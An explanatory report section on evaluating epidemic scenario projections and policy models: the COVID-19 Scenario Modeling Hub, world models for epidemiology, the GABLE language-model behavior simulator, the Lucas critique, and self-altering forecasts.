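Cognizant's method recommends schedules, while the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which started in December 2020, leaves the choice of options to people. The Hub's organizers ask health officials what they need to know, write a few scenarios, and have several teams project the epidemic under each. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 rounds between February 2021 and November 2022. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for 12 to 52 weeks.

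Nearly every round had four scenarios, made by crossing two levels of one unknown or decision with two levels of another. Here is an invented round about vaccinating children, with projected admissions:

| | Variant spreads slightly faster | Variant spreads much faster |
|---|---|---|
| Children vaccinated | 300 | 700 |
| Children not vaccinated | 400 | 1,000 |

Comparing the entries in a column gives the effect of the decision, which is 100 admissions in one case and 300 in the other. Vaccination helps in both, so an official can choose it without knowing how fast the variant spreads. If the better choice differed between the columns, she would know to find that out first.

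The organizers tried to choose levels that would *bracket* the true value, such as 70% and 80% for a vaccination rate that might fall anywhere between them. Of the 28 axes in the 14 published rounds, Howerton and colleagues could check 19 against later data, and the levels on 14 of those bracketed the real value for most of the period. Weekly vaccination rates fell between the two levels in only 55% of weeks. Howerton and colleagues could not check the axis for restrictions such as limits on gatherings, which was used in three early rounds and matters most to the official in this report.

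New variants did the most to make the scenarios inaccurate. In seven of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios had not foreseen took over, on average 22 weeks into the projection. The hub took five weeks on average to publish results after the scenarios were agreed, and Omicron arrived so suddenly that the hub never released one round. In the last four of the 16 rounds, the organizers used one scenario axis for the possible arrival of an immune-evading variant. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, describes a later round with six scenarios that projected two years ahead.

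### Scoring a projection whose assumptions did not come true

Suppose a team projects 500 admissions if 80% of people are vaccinated. Only 70% are, and 650 people are admitted. The team was not necessarily wrong, because it never said what would happen at 70%. The gap between the outcome *y* and the projection ŷ<sub>s</sub> for scenario *s* has two parts:

$$y - \hat y_s = (y - y_s) + (y_s - \hat y_s)$$

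where *y*<sub>s</sub> is the number of admissions there would have been if the scenario had come true. The first bracket is the error in the assumptions and the second is the error in the model. Nobody ever observes *y*<sub>s</sub>, so the data give only the sum.

Howerton and colleagues handled this by scoring only the cases in which the first bracket was probably small. They dropped the 79 of 400 projection weeks that came after an unforeseen variant had reached half of all infections. In the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario's assumptions with the recorded vaccination rates and variant properties and kept the closest scenario, or the closest two with equal weight. They scored these "plausible scenario-weeks" with WIS, as if they were ordinary forecasts. The method requires some judgment about what counts as close, and behavior or restrictions may still have differed from what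 a team assumed.

On this test, the hub's combined projection ranked first in 19 of 42 combinations of round and outcome and in the top three in 39. Its 95% intervals contained 79% of the observed case counts, which is too few, but the typical single model's intervals contained only 40%.

The hub averages its models' probabilities after trimming the highest and lowest values, while FluSight takes the median of the teams' values at each quantile. If one model forecasts 100 to 120 admissions and another 300 to 320, averaging their quantiles gives 200 to 220, a range to which neither model gives much probability. Averaging their probabilities gives each of the original ranges a 50% chance. Averaging probabilities makes sense for projections months ahead, when the models differ because they are based on different assumptions about how the epidemic works, and one of them may be right.

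Scoring the scenario closest to what happened doesn't test the projections for the others. In the invented round, the hub will learn how many people are admitted either with children vaccinated or without, but it can't observe both. A model could therefore be exactly right about the scenario that happens and wrong by any amount about the 100 or 300 admissions that vaccination prevents. Howerton and colleagues report that the projections informed national vaccine recommendations, a use that depends on the difference in admissions between scenarios.

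### Hidden infections and data that policy changes

Both the contest and the hub score models against reported figures, and a policy can change those figures without changing the epidemic. Suppose a region has 1,000 infections a week, and testing finds 10% of them, so it reports 100 cases. The government closes bars and opens test centers. Infections fall to 800, testing now finds 20%, and the region reports 160 cases. A model fitted to reported cases would indicate that the policies had made the epidemic worse. This effect occurred in the study by Haug and colleagues, where expanded testing appeared to raise *R*.

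Memon, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Toward World Models for Epidemiology*, propose building the distinction into the model. A *world model*, a term from robotics and game-playing AI, is a learned simulator in which a program can try out actions before taking them. Its core here is two equations:

$$x_{t+1} \sim P(x_{t+1} \mid x_t, a_t), \qquad o_t \sim \Omega(o_t \mid x_t, a_{t-1})$$

The symbol ~ means "drawn at random from". The state *x*<sub>t</sub> is everything that determines the epidemic's future: true infections, immunity, who meets whom, how willing people are to comply, and slow changes such as new variants. Nobody observes it directly. The action *a*<sub>t</sub> is the decision, and the first equation describes how the state changes under it. The observation *o*<sub>t</sub> is what the health agency sees, such as reported cases. In the second equation, the observation depends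 on the last action as well as the state, so opening test centers can raise reported cases while infections fall. A third part of the model chooses each action based on past observations and actions.

Memon and colleagues illustrate the idea with three case studies, which they describe as intentionally minimal. The first is a simulation in which people misreport whether they wear masks or are vaccinated. The health authority overestimates compliance, responds too weakly, and takes longer to bring the reproduction number below 1. They cite a Kenyan study of such misreporting, in which 12% of people reported not wearing a mask, while direct observation put the share near 90%. The second case study examines data revision by tracking how reported flu-like illness in several Latin American countries approaches its final value over the following weeks, faster in some countries than in others.

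The third case study comes closest to what an official needs. The model reproduces observed hospital admissions, then runs again with earlier vaccination and stricter mask rules. The two runs match until the policy changes, after which admissions reach a lower and later peak under the stricter policy. Memon and colleagues point out that a forecast based only on the observed history cannot produce the second run's curve.

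That is true, but the divergence does not test the model, because a simulator in which vaccines and masks reduce infection will show fewer admissions when it has more of both. The harder question is how large the gap should be, which cannot be determined from the identical history. The two invented regions of the previous section also shared a history, and a world model fitted to it would need evidence from elsewhere, such as a staggered introduction, to distinguish one region from the other.

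They also ran a larger experiment on data from all 50 US states. A language model fine-tuned on COVID-19 data served as the simulator, and other language models proposed restrictions for six weeks from 5 September 2022. Simulated admissions fell by 46.5% under GPT-4o mini's proposals, compared with 37.1% under the measures that states took. Further tuning of a smaller model, Qwen-7B, with feedback from the simulator increased the reduction under its proposals from 39.1% to 48.7%. No state carried out any of these proposals. As in the Pandemic Response Challenge, the same simulator was used to guide the search and to score the results.

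### A language model that simulates behavior

In Memon's equations, the public's response to a policy is part of the hidden state, but someone still has to specify that response. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this. The system, GABLE, starts from the diaries of 650 French people who recorded everyone they met on an ordinary weekday before the pandemic. For each week, the program gives the language model one person's age and diary, the restrictions in force, how long they have lasted, and the latest epidemic figures. The language model returns a list of the contacts that would still take place. For example, a 45-year-old with eight contacts might keep the two at home and one at work.

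The program tallies the remaining contacts in a table of how often four age groups meet one another. A standard compartmental model uses these contacts to project infections and hospital admissions. The program then includes the projected admissions in the next week's question to the language model, so a worsening epidemic can make the simulated people more careful even if the rules stay the same.

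The team simulated contacts for each week from March 2020 to July 2021, and the results were plausible. Contacts fell from 12.67 a day before the pandemic to between 3.15 and 3.74 in the first lockdown, depending on which of three language models the team used. An estimate from mobile-phone travel data was 3.44. In the second lockdown, the results from the three models ranged more widely, from 3.98 to 5.83.

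Mao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for forecasting, with 13 weekly starting dates from 14 September to 7 December 2020. They forecast four weeks ahead from each date, assuming that the current restrictions would continue. The table gives the average WIS over all horizons.

| Model | Average WIS |
|---|---|
| GABLE | 1,298 |
| Same epidemic model with the latest travel-based contacts held fixed | 2,443 |
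| Three statistical baselines | 3,047 to 4,148 |

The statistical baselines were an automatically chosen ARIMA model, exponential smoothing (a weighted average in which older values count less) and the Theta method, which splits a series into parts and extrapolates them. One week ahead, ARIMA was as good as GABLE (781 versus 782). GABLE's whole advantage came from weeks two to four. The baselines had only about 20 to 30 weekly values to learn from, and none of them was the persistence baseline. The 13 forecasts overlap and cover one wave in one country, so they provide much less evidence than forecasts of 13 separate epidemics would.

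GABLE's largest errors were in its forecasts of 12 and 26 October, just before France's second national lockdown. Both assumed that the October rules would stay in place, and admissions were then far lower than forecast.

Mao and colleagues therefore repeated all 13 forecasts with the restrictions that France actually adopted, still withholding later admissions from the model. This addresses the first bracket in the hub's scoring problem, because with the true policies as input, most of the remaining error comes from the model itself. The average error was 2.8% one week ahead and 21.7% four weeks ahead, and the projections now turned down at the lockdown. At four weeks they were on average 12.2% too low, so the model tended to overstate how much the restrictions would reduce admissions.

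This is a better check than the contest or the hub could provide, since the model had to predict what would follow a change of policy, but it covers only one lockdown and its relaxation. The team then compared policies that France did not choose. Keeping the late-October rules for four more weeks gave 45.8% more admissions than the lockdown. Closing all schools during the relaxation in late November gave 11.4% fewer, and delaying the relaxation by a week gave 5.3% fewer, although the two options were equally strict on Oxford's index. Mao and colleagues say the validation does not show that any of these estimated effects is accurate.

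The language model's training data also covered 2020. The researchers hid the dates and the name of the disease, but their questions mentioned France and gave exact case totals. When they removed those clues too, WIS rose to 1,380. When they named COVID-19 and the week, it fell to 1,241. Both changes are small and in the direction one would expect if the model recognized the episode. Hiding clues cannot remove what the model learned about how people behave in lockdowns, much of it from text written during this pandemic. The researchers also wrote in the instructions that people grow tired of long restrictions and never comply perfectly, which suggests an answer to the model.

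### Will people respond as they did before?

All these systems assume that people will respond to a policy roughly as they did in the data or text the model learned from. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that this assumption fails when a government changes its policy. People plan around what they expect the government to do, so a relationship estimated under one policy reflects those plans. When the policy changes, the plans change, and so does the relationship. Economists call this argument the *Lucas critique*.

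A policy can change the behavior that a model learned from past data, as could happen with the alternating schedules that Miikkulainen's search found. Suppose the data show that cases grow by 15% in an open week and fall by 20% in a closed one. Over two weeks cases multiply by 1.15 × 0.8 = 0.92, and the epidemic slowly dies out. But the data come from a time when nobody knew when the next open week would be. If everyone knows that shops and offices reopen every second Monday, they can save up their meetings for those weeks. If growth in open weeks rises to 30%, cases multiply by 1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04, and the epidemic grows under the same schedule. This problem is especially likely with a search, because its most interesting suggestions are policies that no government has tried.

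Miikkulainen and colleagues ran their model for Italy from 16 March 2020, when the country was already under lockdown, and it predicted considerably fewer cases than occurred. They suggest that Italians may not yet have followed the rules strictly, because the scale of the pandemic was not evident, while the model had learned mainly from other countries at a later stage. Italy's older population may also have played a part. According to the same model, Britain could have avoided a full lockdown by closing schools on 16 March. That conclusion holds only if the British public in mid-March would have responded as other populations did later, which Italians apparently did not.

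Lucas's argument applies to some parts of an epidemic model more than others. A government announcement can change how many people someone meets, but it does not change the time from infection to symptoms. Compartmental models keep these separate, while a neural network that predicts cases directly from restrictions mixes them. The hub's teams at least state their assumptions about vaccination or variants, so a reader can reject them. Memon's framework lets behavior respond to policy, but modelers still have to estimate that response from the same past data.

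GABLE comes closest to an answer, because its language model is given a description of the situation and can respond differently to a new combination of rules. It is unclear whether the response is right for a new situation. Even when the team supplied the true policies, GABLE's projections were too low after four weeks, for a second lockdown eight months after the first. The assumption is probably safest for a familiar measure over a few weeks, and weakest for a new kind of rule meant to last.

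### Forecasts that change what they predict

People can respond to a forecast as well as to a rule. Suppose a region will have 400 flu admissions next week if everybody carries on as usual. When the agency publishes a forecast *F* above 250, people become more careful, and admissions fall by 4 for every 10 that the forecast exceeds 250:

$$y = 400 - 0.4\,(F - 250)$$

Suppose there would be 400 admissions if people did not react to the forecast, and their reaction prevents 0.4 admissions for each forecast admission above 250. If the agency publishes 400, there will be 340 admissions, and critics will point out that the forecast was 60 too high. The only forecast that would match the outcome is about 357, since 400 − 0.4 × (357 − 250) ≈ 357. To find it, the agency would have to know how strongly people react, which is as hard to estimate as the effect of a restriction.

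The accurate forecast also leads to more illness than the inaccurate one, with 357 admissions instead of 340. Publishing 357 would give the best WIS, but an agency that wanted the fewest patients would be tempted to publish 600. That would work until people noticed that the forecasts were always too high and stopped reacting to them. A forecast probably has little effect on next week's flu admissions, because most of next week's patients are already infected. The effect grows with the forecast horizon and with public fear.

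Governments also react to forecasts, so a forecast that assumes unchanged rules may cause the rules to change. GABLE's forecast of 26 October 2020 was retrospective and so influenced nobody, but it shows how a policy change affects a forecast's score. It described France without a second lockdown. France then locked down, and the forecast was one of the two worst in the test.

An agency can avoid part of the problem by publishing conditional projections, such as 400 admissions if people carry on as usual and 300 if they cut their contacts by a tenth. If the warning makes people more careful, the region moves towards the second scenario, and neither projection becomes false. The agency then has the same scoring problem as the hub, because it has to find out how far people cut their contacts before it can tell whether 300 was a good projection.
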